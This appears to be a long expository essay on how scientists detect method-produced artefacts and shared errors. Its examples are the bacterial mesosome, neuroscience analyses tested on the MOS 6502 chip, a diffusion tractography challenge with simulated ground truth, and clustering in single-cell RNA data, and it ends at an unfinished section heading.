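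Another argument came from intervention. Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1972), in *Morphokinetic Reaction of Cells of Streptococcus faecalis (ATCC 9790) to Specific Inhibition*, found that mesosomes grew when they blocked protein synthesis in living cells while DNA synthesis continued. In their later measurements, the antibiotic chloramphenicol nearly doubled the average area of mesosome in a slice. They took this as a sign that mesosomes were real, since changing the cell's physiology could control their size. But an artefact's size can also depend on the cell. If fixation folds the membrane, it may make larger folds in cells that have accumulated more membrane or DNA. To rule this out, they needed to see the change in unfixed cells.

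### How preparation can fold a membrane

Many laboratories used much the same procedure, treating bacteria with osmium tetroxide and then uranyl acetate before dehydrating them. In 1958 Eduard Kellenberger's group in Geneva published conditions for osmium fixation that became standard. The Scientist's *50 years ago in microscopy* counts 915 citations of that study between 1961 and 1980.

Each of these steps could plausibly alter a membrane. A living bacterium has a high internal pressure that pushes its membrane against the wall. Osmium reacts mainly with the membrane's fatty molecules, and glutaraldehyde links proteins together, but neither makes the whole cell rigid immediately. If the membrane starts to leak before the rest of the cell has set, salts escape, the pressure drops and the contents shrink. The membrane is then too large for the contents, and the excess can fold inwards.

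A small amount of shrinkage would free enough membrane to form bubbles of the kind that Popkin and his colleagues measured. A sphere 1,000 nanometres across, about the size of these cells, has a surface area of 3.14 million square nanometres. If its volume falls by 10 per cent, the area needed to enclose it falls by 6.8 per cent, leaving about 213,000 square nanometres of spare membrane. A bubble 40 nanometres across has a surface area of about 5,000 square nanometres, so the spare membrane could form about forty of them.

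The DNA may also pull on the membrane. Edelstein, Parks and colleagues (1981), in *Nucleoid structure in freeze fractures of Streptococcus faecalis*, added glutaraldehyde to cultures before freezing the cells and saw a network of fibres gradually appear, apparently because strands of the chromosome were clumping together. If these strands are attached to the membrane, they could draw it inwards as they contract, which would explain why mesosomes so often seemed to touch the DNA. Dehydration, a later step, can remove fats and shrink the cell further. Higgins and Daneo-Moore found that glutaraldehyde caused cells to lose some membrane material even before dehydration.

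These mechanisms show that preparation could make mesosomes. To find out whether it did, researchers had to look at cells that had not gone through it.

### Counting mesosomes in fixed and unfixed cells

In freeze-fracture, which can avoid chemical fixation, researchers freeze cells quickly, crack them open in a vacuum, coat the broken surface with a thin metal film and examine the film under the microscope instead of the cell. The method is called freeze-etching if some of the ice evaporates before coating. It seemed at first to confirm the mesosome. In *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis After Freeze-Etching* (1968), Nanninga described mesosomes in frozen cells, but he had grown those cells in glycerol, which limits ice damage, or had fixed them with osmium first. In *The Mesosome of Bacillus subtilis as Affected by Chemical and Physical Fixation* (1971),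 he compared young cells frozen without fixation to cells fixed with osmium, and saw only a few mesosomes in the unfixed cells but many in the fixed ones. He concluded that mesosomes either needed fixation to stabilise them or formed because of it.

Higgins and Daneo-Moore tested this by counting mesosomes in *Streptococcus faecalis*. For most treatments, they examined at least 50 cells that had fractured lengthwise through the middle.

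| Treatment before freezing | Fractures showing a mesosome |
|---|---|
| None, frozen directly | 2% |
| Poured over ice | 6% |
| Glycerol added at 37 °C | 27% |
| Poured over ice, then glycerol added | 50% |
| Osmium tetroxide | 65% |
| Glutaraldehyde | 72% |

They also sliced fixed cells in the conventional way and found mesosomes in 78 per cent of those fixed with glutaraldehyde and 66 to 68 per cent of those fixed with osmium. Slicing and fracturing gave similar figures for cells fixed the same way, but fracturing gave very different figures for fixed and unfixed cells. Fixation therefore affected the result far more than the choice between slicing and fracturing did.

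Higgins and Daneo-Moore nevertheless concluded that mesosomes were real. They first asked whether cells might grow mesosomes while the fixative was taking effect. Using radioactive ingredients, they found that both fixatives quickly stopped the cells from making DNA, protein and membrane. This ruled out growth, but the cells could still have folded their existing membrane into mesosomes.

They then proposed that a fracture straight across an unfixed mesosome is too faint to see, but that fixatives and glycerol make the mesosome break along its surface, where it is visible. Glycerol mattered to this argument because it is not a fixative, yet it revealed mesosomes in roughly the same places. But a 20 per cent glycerol solution can draw water out of a cell, so it might have folded the membrane as well. When they checked the ordinary cell membrane for the proposed effect, neither treatment changed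 how it broke. They had to assume that mesosome membrane behaved differently, and acknowledged that they did not know the mechanism.

The counts alone could not establish whether mesosomes were real, because a real structure can be invisible without a fixative. The DNA region was invisible in the unfixed frozen cells that Edelstein and colleagues studied, but nobody concluded from this that bacteria lack DNA.

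### Frozen slices and damaged cells

Other comparisons soon made the mesosome harder to defend. In the 1970s, Manuel Silva and colleagues compared different ways of fixing several bacteria and found that the internal membranes looked different depending on the fixation. After comparing preparation methods, Hans Ebersold, Jean-Louis Cordier and Peter Lüthy concluded in 1981 that mesosomes were "method dependent artifacts".

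Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, then examined slices of frozen cells with the water still in them. They used no fixative, stain or dehydration, though they added glucose to protect the cells from ice. They found no mesosomes in these cells, but large numbers appeared when they fixed cells with osmium.

Slices of rapidly frozen, unfixed cells answered the objection that mesosomes were present in such cells but invisible. Because the cells were sliced, the result did not depend on how a mesosome would fracture. The slices also showed the ordinary cell membrane, as a double layer 5.5 nanometres thick in *S. aureus*, and a bag packed with similar membrane should have been at least as easy to see. The DNA region appeared only as a vague area in the middle of the cell, so the method was still a poor guide to some other structures.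 Further work with rapid freezing persuaded most microbiologists during the 1980s, although a few still considered the question open.

Researchers have since found mesosome-like folds in bacteria exposed to antibiotics or to defensins, small proteins that animals use to kill microbes. One explanation is that these substances damage the membrane or the wall, as fixatives do. If so, the folds are a real response to injury, though not an organelle of healthy cells. Comparing treated and untreated cells that were chemically fixed in the same way can show that the treatment changes something. To show that the folds existed before fixation, researchers also need to freeze treated cells quickly.

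### When agreement between methods counts

The mesosome matters to philosophers because it seems to be a counterexample to a common argument for believing in what microscopes show. Nederbragt (2003) starts from Hacking's well-known version of the argument. Hacking's example was the dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear as dark spots in an electron microscope. Fluorescence microscopes, which use light, show the same arrangement of spots, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if two such different processes produced the same false picture. Wimsatt's criterion of robustness generalises this argument.

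The strength of the argument can be calculated with Bayes' rule. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the structure exists ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not).

Suppose the structure is as likely to exist as not, and each method gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if it exists and 0.3 if it does not. One positive result multiplies the odds that the structure exists by 0.9/0.3, or 3, which raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent. If the methods err independently, three positive results multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the probability to 27/28, or about 96 per cent.

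Now suppose that all three methods begin with the same preparation step, which makes them right or wrong together. The second and third results are then certain to match the first, whether or not the structure exists. The probability therefore stays at 75 per cent, however many such methods are added.

Real methods usually share only some of their errors. Suppose that, when the structure is absent, there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared step creates it and all three methods give a false positive. In the remaining cases, each method independently gives a false positive with probability 0.125, which keeps its overall false positive rate at 0.3 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). The chance of three false positives is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 0.202, rather than 0.027. If the methods still err independently when the structure exists, the chance of three correct positives is 0.9³, or 0.729. Three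 positives therefore raise the odds that the structure exists by a factor of only 3.6, to a probability of 78 per cent, barely more than a single method gives.

Shared errors matter just as much when a new method disagrees with the old ones. With the same error rates, a negative result has probability 0.1 if the structure exists and 0.7 if it does not, so it divides the odds by 7.

| Results | If the three positives are independent | If they count as one |
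|---|---|---|
| Three positives | 96% | 75% |
| Three positives and one independent negative | 79% | 30% |
| Three positives and two independent negatives | 36% | 6% |

Two microbiologists could therefore agree about every result and still disagree about whether the mesosome was real, if only one of them regarded the older methods as independent. These error rates are illustrative, and nobody knew the true ones for bacterial membranes.

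### Rasmussen, Culp and Hudson

Nicolas Rasmussen argued in *Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes* (1993) that robustness fails as a test of what is real. For about fifteen years, microscopists treated images from a variety of preparations as evidence for the mesosome, then concluded that the preparations had produced it. *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) quotes his claim that the microscopists did not use robustness to "decide reliably between conflicting observations". Rasmussen compared the case to the sociologist Harry Collins's experimenter's regress, in which researchers can tell whether an experiment worked only by whether it gave the right result, but they disagree about what the right result is.

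In Higgins and Daneo-Moore's 1974 study, most of the osmium experiments showed mesosomes in only 8 to 14 per cent of fractures. The figure of 65 per cent came from the cleanest fractures. Higgins and Daneo-Moore left out smeared fractures partly because these rarely showed mesosomes, which comes close to judging a specimen by the result they expected. But smearing is also a visible defect, which gave them another reason to exclude these fractures, and they applied the same rule to unfixed cells.

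But the regress ended, because nobody doubted that bacteria have a cell membrane. Dubochet and colleagues could therefore check that their slices showed membrane without first deciding whether mesosomes existed. The earlier agreement is also a weaker objection to robustness than Rasmussen suggests, because most of the preparations shared chemical fixation, and the main exceptions exposed the cells to glycerol or stripped off their walls. The case shows that counting methods is a mistake, but Wimsatt had already required the methods to be independent.

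Culp made a similar reply. She argued that, on a fuller reading of the literature, the more robust body of data was ultimately against the mesosome, and that microscopists used robustness and had good reason to. The experiments support her if the results are grouped by likely source of error. A simple count could have favoured the mesosome, which appeared with two fixatives, in slices and fractures, with glycerol and in burst cells. When grouped, many of these results count as one piece of evidence about disturbed membranes. The negative results were not fully independent either, since all came from frozen cells. The difficulty for Culp is that microbiologists could group the results properly only after they had learned what fixation does to a membrane, and they could not learn that from agreement between methods.

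Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, criticised Culp's account and doubted that robustness has much evidential value. He argued that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", meaning they identified a reliable procedure and accepted its result. This describes well why the frozen slices were persuasive, since someone who trusts a method that leaves out fixation, staining and dehydration does not need to count how many other methods agree with it. Rasmussen replied in 2001 that the microbiologists had no constant method. Hudson later re-examined the same papers and argued that they did have one.

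Hudson's account still has to explain how researchers know that a procedure is reliable. Leaving out preparation steps was not enough to make a procedure reliable, because freeze-fracture of unfixed cells also left them out and failed to show the DNA. The frozen slices were convincing because they showed the membrane and because mesosomes appeared when the researchers added osmium. Hudson's account therefore seems closest to how microbiologists reached their conclusion, but they trusted the procedure partly because they had compared it with another one. This comparison was useful because the two methods disagreed and researchers could trace the disagreement to a particular step.

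### Finding out whether errors are shared

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* says that methods can be independent by using different physical processes, as light and electron microscopes do, or by relying on different theoretical assumptions. Methods that are independent in either sense can still share errors. If a researcher fixes a culture with osmium and then divides it between a light microscope and an electron microscope, any damage from the osmium will be in both samples. Repeating the experiment does not expose the error either, and the encyclopedia cites the mesosome as a result that was perfectly replicable but wrong.

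Researchers can look for shared errors by listing every step from the living cell to the picture, finding the steps that several methods share, and changing one of them while keeping the rest the same. Higgins and Daneo-Moore's table comes close to this, since the fracturing stayed the same while the treatment varied. If the result changes with the shared step, agreement among methods that include that step is weak evidence. The change does not show which result is correct, so researchers also need to check that the method with the negative result could have detected the structure.

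Researchers can also measure shared errors directly, using samples whose contents are known. Suppose two methods each misjudge 30 of 100 such samples. If their errors are independent, both should misjudge roughly 9 of the same samples (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). If both misjudge the same 28, they count as little more than one method. Such a test can reveal shared errors that nobody suspected from the list of steps, as when many research groups reported the same false fibre bundles in a simulated brain. Microbiologists in the 1960s could not run this test, because they had no bacteria already known to have or lack mesosomes.

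## Neuroscience methods tried on known wiring: a microprocessor and simulated brain fibres

Like the microbiologists who studied mesosomes, neuroscientists rarely have ground truth, because nobody understands a brain well enough to tell whether most analyses of it are right. But they can run the same analyses on something people already understand. Two research teams did this, one with a 1970s computer chip and one with a simulated brain scan. In both tests, standard methods produced orderly results, but many of these were false or explained very little.

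### A chip as a model organism

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. As Jonas and Kording (2017) recount in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, he suggested that biologists would get many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them, and note which damaged parts went with which faults. A radio is much simpler than a brain, so Jonas and Kording chose to study the MOS 6502 instead, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari video game console used a nearly identical chip.

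An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Each transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. The team's simulator computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire over time, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only their startup.

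Engineers can describe this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on particular parts, such as the registers, which hold one byte each, or the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead someone towards this description. They also tested the common belief that neuroscience lacks data more than methods, since they had all the data they could want about the chip.

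### What each method returned

Jonas and Kording first took an algorithm they had already developed to sort neurons into types by their connections, and applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. It found several types of transistor. One type held stored bits in step with the clock, two others served mostly as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires. Physically, however, the transistors were all of one type. Jonas and Kording call the result superficially impressive, which seems a little harsh, because the groups do match differences in what the transistors do in the circuit. The groups reflect different positions in the wiring rather than different kinds of component, and identifying them does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

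Jonas and Kording drew tuning curves, which show how often a neuron fires at each value of a stimulus, for single transistors. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, much as some neurons in the visual system do. Jonas and Kording knew from the circuit that none of the five transistors they show has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the curves reflect different stages of the game, since the picture and the running code change from one stage to the next.

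They then looked for transistors that switched together. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were barely correlated, yet large groups switched together much more often than if each had acted independently. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But the pattern can arise in almost any large group. Suppose 64 units are equally variable and every pair has a correlation of only 0.05. The variance of the number active at once is then 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times what it would be for independent units, whatever the units are and however they interact.

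Electrodes and brain scanners often record the combined activity of many neurons, so Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over small areas of the chip. The averages had rhythms that differed from area to area, and their power fell with frequency roughly as it does in brain recordings. Some neuroscientists regard this fall in power as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a critical point between quiet and runaway activity, and others think rhythms help brain regions communicate. On the chip, the rhythms were by-products of a program that repeats its steps.

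The averaged signals also allowed a test of Granger causality, a common way to estimate which brain regions influence others. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if the past of X and Y together predicts Y better than the past of Y alone. The method correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it indicated an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A false influence like the one in the decoder can appear when two parts respond to the same thing at slightly different times, because the earlier response helps predict the later one.

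Finally, Jonas and Kording used a method that describes the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of a few underlying signals. It approximates a table X, with one row for each transistor and one column for each moment, by a product WH. The rows of H are the underlying signals, and W gives the amount of each signal in each transistor. Neither W nor H contains negative numbers. Jonas and Kording set the number of signals to six by hand because that gave the most interpretable results, then compared the six with 25 known signals in the chip. Two closely followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

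Finding the clock and the read-write signal was arguably the study's best result. Both signals are present in the recordings, and the chip uses them. But every program on this chip depends on the clock, so finding it reveals almost nothing about how the chip runs any particular program. A discovered structure can therefore be real and used by the system but still explain very little about how the system works.

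### The Donkey Kong transistor

None of these methods changed anything in the chip. To intervene, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game started | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two games failed | 200 | 6% |
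| One game failed | 186 | 5% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

The 6502's transistors carry out small operations, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. If disabling one of them stops only Donkey Kong, anyone who repeats the intervention will see that game fail and the other two start. Calling the part a "Donkey Kong transistor" would still misdescribe what it does. The 6502 went on sale in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong came out, so its designers cannot have set a transistor aside for that game.

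The selectivity comes partly from the choice of games. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong's start-up code uses a certain instruction. A transistor needed for that instruction will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game that also uses the instruction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* by distinguishing causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a part affects a behaviour without showing which operation the part performs.

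The results also depend on how Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors. Many transistors in such a chip connect a wire to ground when they are on. If one is stuck on, it can hold its wire at 0 and disrupt every circuit that takes input from it, so a game might fail even though it could have run without that transistor. The test could also miss real functions, because a transistor that mattered only when a player moved the joystick would be among the 1,565 that had no effect.

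Lesions are more informative when the behaviour being tested corresponds to a particular part. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects the few that have trouble only with their video output. Their damage overlaps at the video card, and she correctly concludes that the display needs the card. Her method works because one card handles video, whereas no part of the 6502 is dedicated to running Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. But they consider locating a function only a first step towards understanding it, and Brown's tale also ends with the question of whether anyone has understood how the computer works.

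### Is a chip a fair test?

Results from a microprocessor may not apply to a brain, because neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, have far more inputs, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording accept that this calls for caution, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, few modules and no randomness, and the experimenter can observe or change anything in it. Their argument is a good one for tuning curves, because a tuning curve that misleads on a simple, fully recorded system can hardly be more trustworthy in a brain.

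The reply is stronger for lesions. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, compares the chip with larval zebrafish in which Vladimirov and colleagues had destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity correlated with swimming. The effects varied, and the fish swam more often after damage to one area thought to be important for swimming. Brain damage more often changes an animal's behaviour somewhat, whereas a damaged chip tends to crash or run normally. Benster also points out that Jonas and Kording did not try stimulation. An experimenter could set the inputs of one transistor and measure its output, then do the same with small groups, and work up to gates and adders. This would probably work on the chip, but only because engineers built it in modules, and Benster adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of that kind.

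Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained networks as a better test. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and they can be trained to perform difficult tasks. Lindsay argues that the test system need not work like a brain as long as it does not violate the method's assumptions. This condition could excuse some of the failures on the chip. The method that found the clock, for example, assumes that signals simply add together, and transistor signals do not. But as Jonas and Kording note, neither do signals in neurons, so anyone who offers this excuse must also explain why the method should work on brains.

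Lindsay sees an advantage in the fact that nobody knows in advance which algorithm a trained network has learned. Analysts who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing, or test their methods only on the kinds of answer they expect. Jonas and Kording could be open to this criticism, since they chose six signals because they were easy to interpret, although steering would have made their methods look better than they were. Lindsay wants researchers to use an analysis to predict the result of a new experiment on the network, and then run the experiment. In several studies that Lindsay cites, researchers intervened on trained networks or compared them in this way. They found that a unit's preference for one kind of input is a poor guide to its importance, and that networks with more selective units can perform worse. These findings support Jonas and Kording's doubts about tuning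 curves, and they come from a system closer to a brain than a microprocessor is.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* responds directly to this challenge by describing work on a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly is heading. The author worked out the effective wiring, then searched for connection strengths that would make a model behave like the biological circuit. This is encouraging, but the author already knew what the circuit was for, and Jonas and Kording deliberately worked without that kind of guidance.

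### Silencing and lesions in zebra finches

Interventions can mislead in brains as well as in chips. Hu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Otchy and colleagues on zebra finches, songbirds that learn a song when young and repeat it with little variation. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately worsened the birds' songs. Permanently destroying the same region also damaged the song, but the song then recovered.

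An experimenter who only silenced the region would probably have concluded that it produces part of the song, while one who only listened to birds some time after the lesion would have concluded that it has nothing to do with singing. Otchy and colleagues explained the difference by looking at a second region, which receives signals from the first and helps to control song. Suddenly silencing the first region disturbed activity in the second. After a permanent lesion, that activity recovered within days, and the song recovered over the same period. So the brief silencing showed what happens when the second region suddenly loses an input, rather than what the first region contributes to the song. A transistor stuck on can mislead in much the same way, by disrupting circuits whose work does not depend on it.

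Permanent lesions are not a safe standard either, because other parts of a brain can take over the work of the part that is gone. Even a brief intervention can miss a function if another part can also perform it. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neural activity on both sides of a frontal area predicted the movement. When the experimenters silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had not returned to that pattern by the end of the wait. Silencing only one side could have suggested that the mouse did not need this activity to be continuous, when in fact the other side could restore it. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* cites several studies in which single-lesion experiments gave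 insufficient or biased evidence about causes.

### How diffusing water becomes a map of fibres

Jonas and Kording could tell whether a result was right, but they did not score each method by counting its errors. A competition over maps of the brain's long-range wiring scored methods this way. The brain's white matter consists largely of axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, and many of them run together in bundles. Tractography traces these bundles in living people by measuring the movement of water, which diffuses more easily along an axon than across it.

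A scanner can make its image sensitive to movement in a chosen direction. The more the water moves in that direction, the weaker the signal becomes. In the simplest model,

S = S₀ × e^(−bD),

where S₀ is the signal without this sensitivity, b is a setting of the scanner and D measures how fast water diffuses in the chosen direction. The competition's simulated scan used b = 1,000 seconds per square millimetre. For water between the axons, D was 0.0012 square millimetres per second along the fibres and 0.0003 across them. The signal therefore falls to 30 per cent of its original strength along the fibres but only to 74 per cent across them. By repeating the measurement in many directions, 32 in this case, researchers can estimate which way the fibres run in each small block of the image, called a voxel.

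A program then starts at some point, takes a short step in the local direction, reads the direction at the new point, and repeats this until it reaches the edge of the white matter. *Bounding tractogram redundancy* calls the resulting path a streamline and the full set of streamlines a tractogram. According to *A new method for accurate in vivo mapping of human brain connections*, each streamline stands for a group of axons that share a path rather than a single axon, because axons are a few micrometres wide while voxels measure millimetres.

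The directions within voxels do not determine where fibres go. Suppose a voxel contains one direction running north to south and another running east to west. Two bundles might cross there, or a bundle from the north might bend east while another from the south bends west. Both arrangements can give the same measurement. In other places, bundles squeeze together and run side by side before spreading out again. If six bundles pass through such a bottleneck, there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to join an entrance to an exit, and only six are right. Every voxel within the bottleneck may contain a single direction, so a program cannot tell which six are right.

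### The tractography challenge

In *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017) measured how much harm this does. They took a detailed scan of one volunteer, ran tractography on it, and had a radiologist pick out 25 major bundles. From these bundles they simulated a new scan like one a hospital might produce, with noise, distortion and head movement. The simulated brain contained only these 25 bundles, so they were the ground truth. Twenty research groups from 12 countries submitted 96 tractograms.

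| Average per submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Real bundles found, at least in part | 21 of 25 |
| Share of a real bundle's volume recovered | 36% |
| False bundles | 88 |
| Streamlines that joined truly connected regions | 54% |
| Streamlines that joined unconnected regions | 36% |
| Streamlines that joined no regions | 10% |

The groups missed few bundles, but they reported about four false bundles for every real one. The same results look much better when reported as specificity, the share of absent bundles that a submission correctly leaves out, which averaged 93 per cent. But the 25 bundles had 50 end regions, which allowed 1,250 false pairings, so the other 7 per cent amounts to an average of about 88 false bundles per submission.

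If these errors had been independent, comparing the submissions would have exposed them. With a 7 per cent chance of each false pairing appearing in any one submission, practically none would have appeared in more than half of the 96, but 41 did. Only 64 bundles, real or false, appeared in more than half of the submissions, so a bundle with majority support was more likely to be false than real. The submissions shared a source of error, just as the preparations that showed mesosomes did. Some of the agreement may come from groups that submitted several similar tractograms, but every group faced the same bottlenecks.

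Between 81 and 95 per cent of submissions contained certain false bundles that resembled tracts known or debated in the literature on real brains, including the arcuate fasciculus. The competition therefore served as a null test, in which most programs reported a tract like this when it was absent. Finding one in a tractogram is thus weak evidence that it is present, and researchers need support from dissection or another method. The result does not show that people lack an arcuate fasciculus, and Maier-Hein and colleagues plan to include parts of it in a later simulation.

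Better scanners would not solve the problem. Maier-Hein and colleagues gave two programs the true fibre directions, with no noise, in voxels as small as half a millimetre. On average, the programs recovered 76 per cent of the volume of the real bundles but still produced 102 false ones, and they never produced fewer than 73. Even perfect information of this kind is compatible with several different sets of connections, which is called a problem of identifiability.

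Renauld, Théberge and colleagues (2023), in *Validate your white matter tractography algorithms*, re-examined the same 96 submissions and found that the original scoring system had sometimes assigned streamlines to the wrong bundle. Even the ground truth did not get a perfect score when they entered it as a submission. With corrected scoring, 25 submissions had found the posterior commissure, a very thin bundle, up from 2. The main conclusions held, since most submissions still found most bundles and only about half of their streamlines were valid. But Renauld and colleagues stopped counting false bundles, because the count depends heavily on how a program groups stray streamlines, and a few misplaced ones can raise it quickly. The figure of 88 false bundles is therefore less reliable than the finding that nearly half of the streamlines were wrong.

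### Checks against real axons

In animals, researchers can compare tractography with tracers, substances injected into the living brain that axons carry along their length. After the animal dies, the tracer shows where the axons went. According to *A new method for accurate in vivo mapping of human brain connections*, Thomas and colleagues made this comparison with high-quality scans and concluded that the accuracy of tractography is inherently limited. Settings that found more of the real connections also produced more false ones. Similarly, submissions to the competition that recovered more of a bundle's volume also tended to extend further outside it.

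Tracers can also indicate how strong a connection is. *Tractography passes the test*, which reports a later challenge with simulated fibres, cites a study that compared tractography's estimates with tracer results for connections within one hemisphere of the monkey brain. The two correlated at r = 0.59, so the estimates accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in the tracer results (0.59²). That makes them useful for comparing groups of connections, but not reliable enough for judging any particular one.

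Programs have improved since the competition. Renauld and colleagues ran a newer processing pipeline on the simulated scan. The pipeline scored 64 per cent on a measure that rewards covering a bundle and penalises going outside it, against 58 per cent for the best of the original entries. Researchers still use tractography to study brain networks and plan surgery, partly because no other method can map these connections in a living person. Newer programs may avoid more false bundles by adding information about anatomy or tissue structure. The ambiguity is in the measurement, so it will still affect any algorithm in 2026 that relies on local directions alone.

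### What carries over to the brain

Failure on a known system counts against a method if the system meets the method's assumptions and is no harder than the real target. The test with perfect fibre directions meets this condition well, since no real scan could provide better directions. Success supports the method only to the extent that the known system resembles the target. This limit, called the transfer problem, also applies when researchers test sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features.

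The share of a program's reported bundles that are real may not carry over to other data, even when its error rates do. In the simulated brain, only 25 of 1,275 possible pairings were real. A program that finds 85 per cent of real bundles and reports 7 per cent of absent ones would return about 21 real bundles and 88 false ones, so roughly one in five would be real. If 250 of the pairings had been real, the same program would have returned about 212 real bundles and 72 false ones, so roughly three in four would have been real. Nobody knows how many pairings are real in a human brain at this level of detail. The error rates would probably change too, because more bundles would mean more shared bottlenecks. Maier-Hein and colleagues accordingly say that users should not expect the competition's ratios in their own data.

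Głąbska, Chintaluri and Wójcik (2016), in *Collection of Simulated Data from a Thalamocortical Network Model*, argue that a simulation used as ground truth should resemble the system under study as closely as possible and should also model the recording. They simulated 3,560 neurons from a rat's brain and stored the electric currents through each part of every cell, so that other researchers can calculate what an electrode at any position would pick up. An analysis that works on the simulated currents might fail on the mixture of signals that reaches an electrode.

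The simulated scan in the competition included realistic faults, but its anatomy was less realistic. Renauld and colleagues list several differences from real brains, including a cerebellar bundle that loops back along a path unknown in human anatomy. The ground truth also came from tractography, which could favour programs similar to the one Maier-Hein and colleagues used to make it. Developers now use scores on this one simulated brain to tune their programs, so a higher score may partly reflect tuning to its peculiarities.

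Tests on real brains avoid some of these difficulties, but they are hard to do in people. Tracer studies require injecting a tracer into a living brain and examining the brain after death, so the evidence comes from animals. Anatomists can dissect fibre bundles in human brains after death, but Maier-Hein and colleagues note that the usual dissection method shares some of tractography's limitations where fibres form complex arrangements.

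## Cell types: clusters of gene activity checked against other measurements

Biologists once sorted neurons into types mainly by their shape. Since the 2010s they have also measured which genes are active in each of many thousands of cells, and used programs to group cells with similar activity. The groups are candidate cell types, and atlases of the mouse brain now contain more than 5,000 of them. The groups alone are weak evidence that a tissue contains that many kinds of cell, since Jonas and Kording's wiring analysis sorted physically identical transistors into several types. But biologists can often check the groups against a second kind of measurement that the program did not use.

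### From cells to clusters

A gene is active in a cell when the cell copies it into RNA. In single-cell RNA sequencing, researchers separate a tissue into single cells, attach a different chemical barcode to the RNA of each cell, and sequence all the RNA together. The barcodes show which cell each molecule came from. This produces a table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene, and a count of RNA molecules in each entry. Many entries are zero, partly because the procedure captures only a fraction of a cell's RNA.

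*TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes the standard analysis. Principal component analysis (PCA) first replaces each cell's tens of thousands of gene counts with a few dozen numbers that preserve as much of the variation among cells as possible. A program then links each cell to the cells most similar to it to form a network. Finally, a clustering program, usually Leiden, divides the network into groups with many links within them and few between them.

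Leiden searches for the division with the highest score. In a common version, each group contributes

L − γK²/(4m)

to the score, where L is the number of links inside the group, K is the number of link ends attached to its cells, and m is the number of links in the whole network. K²/(4m) is roughly how many links the group would contain if links joined cells at random. The researcher sets γ, the resolution.

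Some division gets the highest score even if the cells form no groups at all. Suppose N cells lie evenly around a ring, without a gap anywhere, and the program links each cell to its k nearest neighbours on either side. Cutting the ring into g equal arcs breaks gk(k + 1)/2 links, and the subtracted terms add up to γkN/g. The score is therefore highest when

g = √(2γN/(k + 1)).

With 10,000 cells, ten neighbours on each side and γ = 1, the best division has about 43 groups. Raising γ to 4 increases this to about 85. Leaving γ at 1 and sampling 40,000 cells from the same ring also gives about 85.

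Bioconductor's *Chapter 5 Clustering*, part of a handbook for analysts, compares clustering to a microscope, with the resolution setting used to zoom in and out. This is a reasonable way to explore a tissue, but it does not identify a right setting for counting cell types. In *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*, Sant, Mucke and Corces (2024) observe that users often try several settings and keep the result that matches their intuition.

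### Islands in two-dimensional plots

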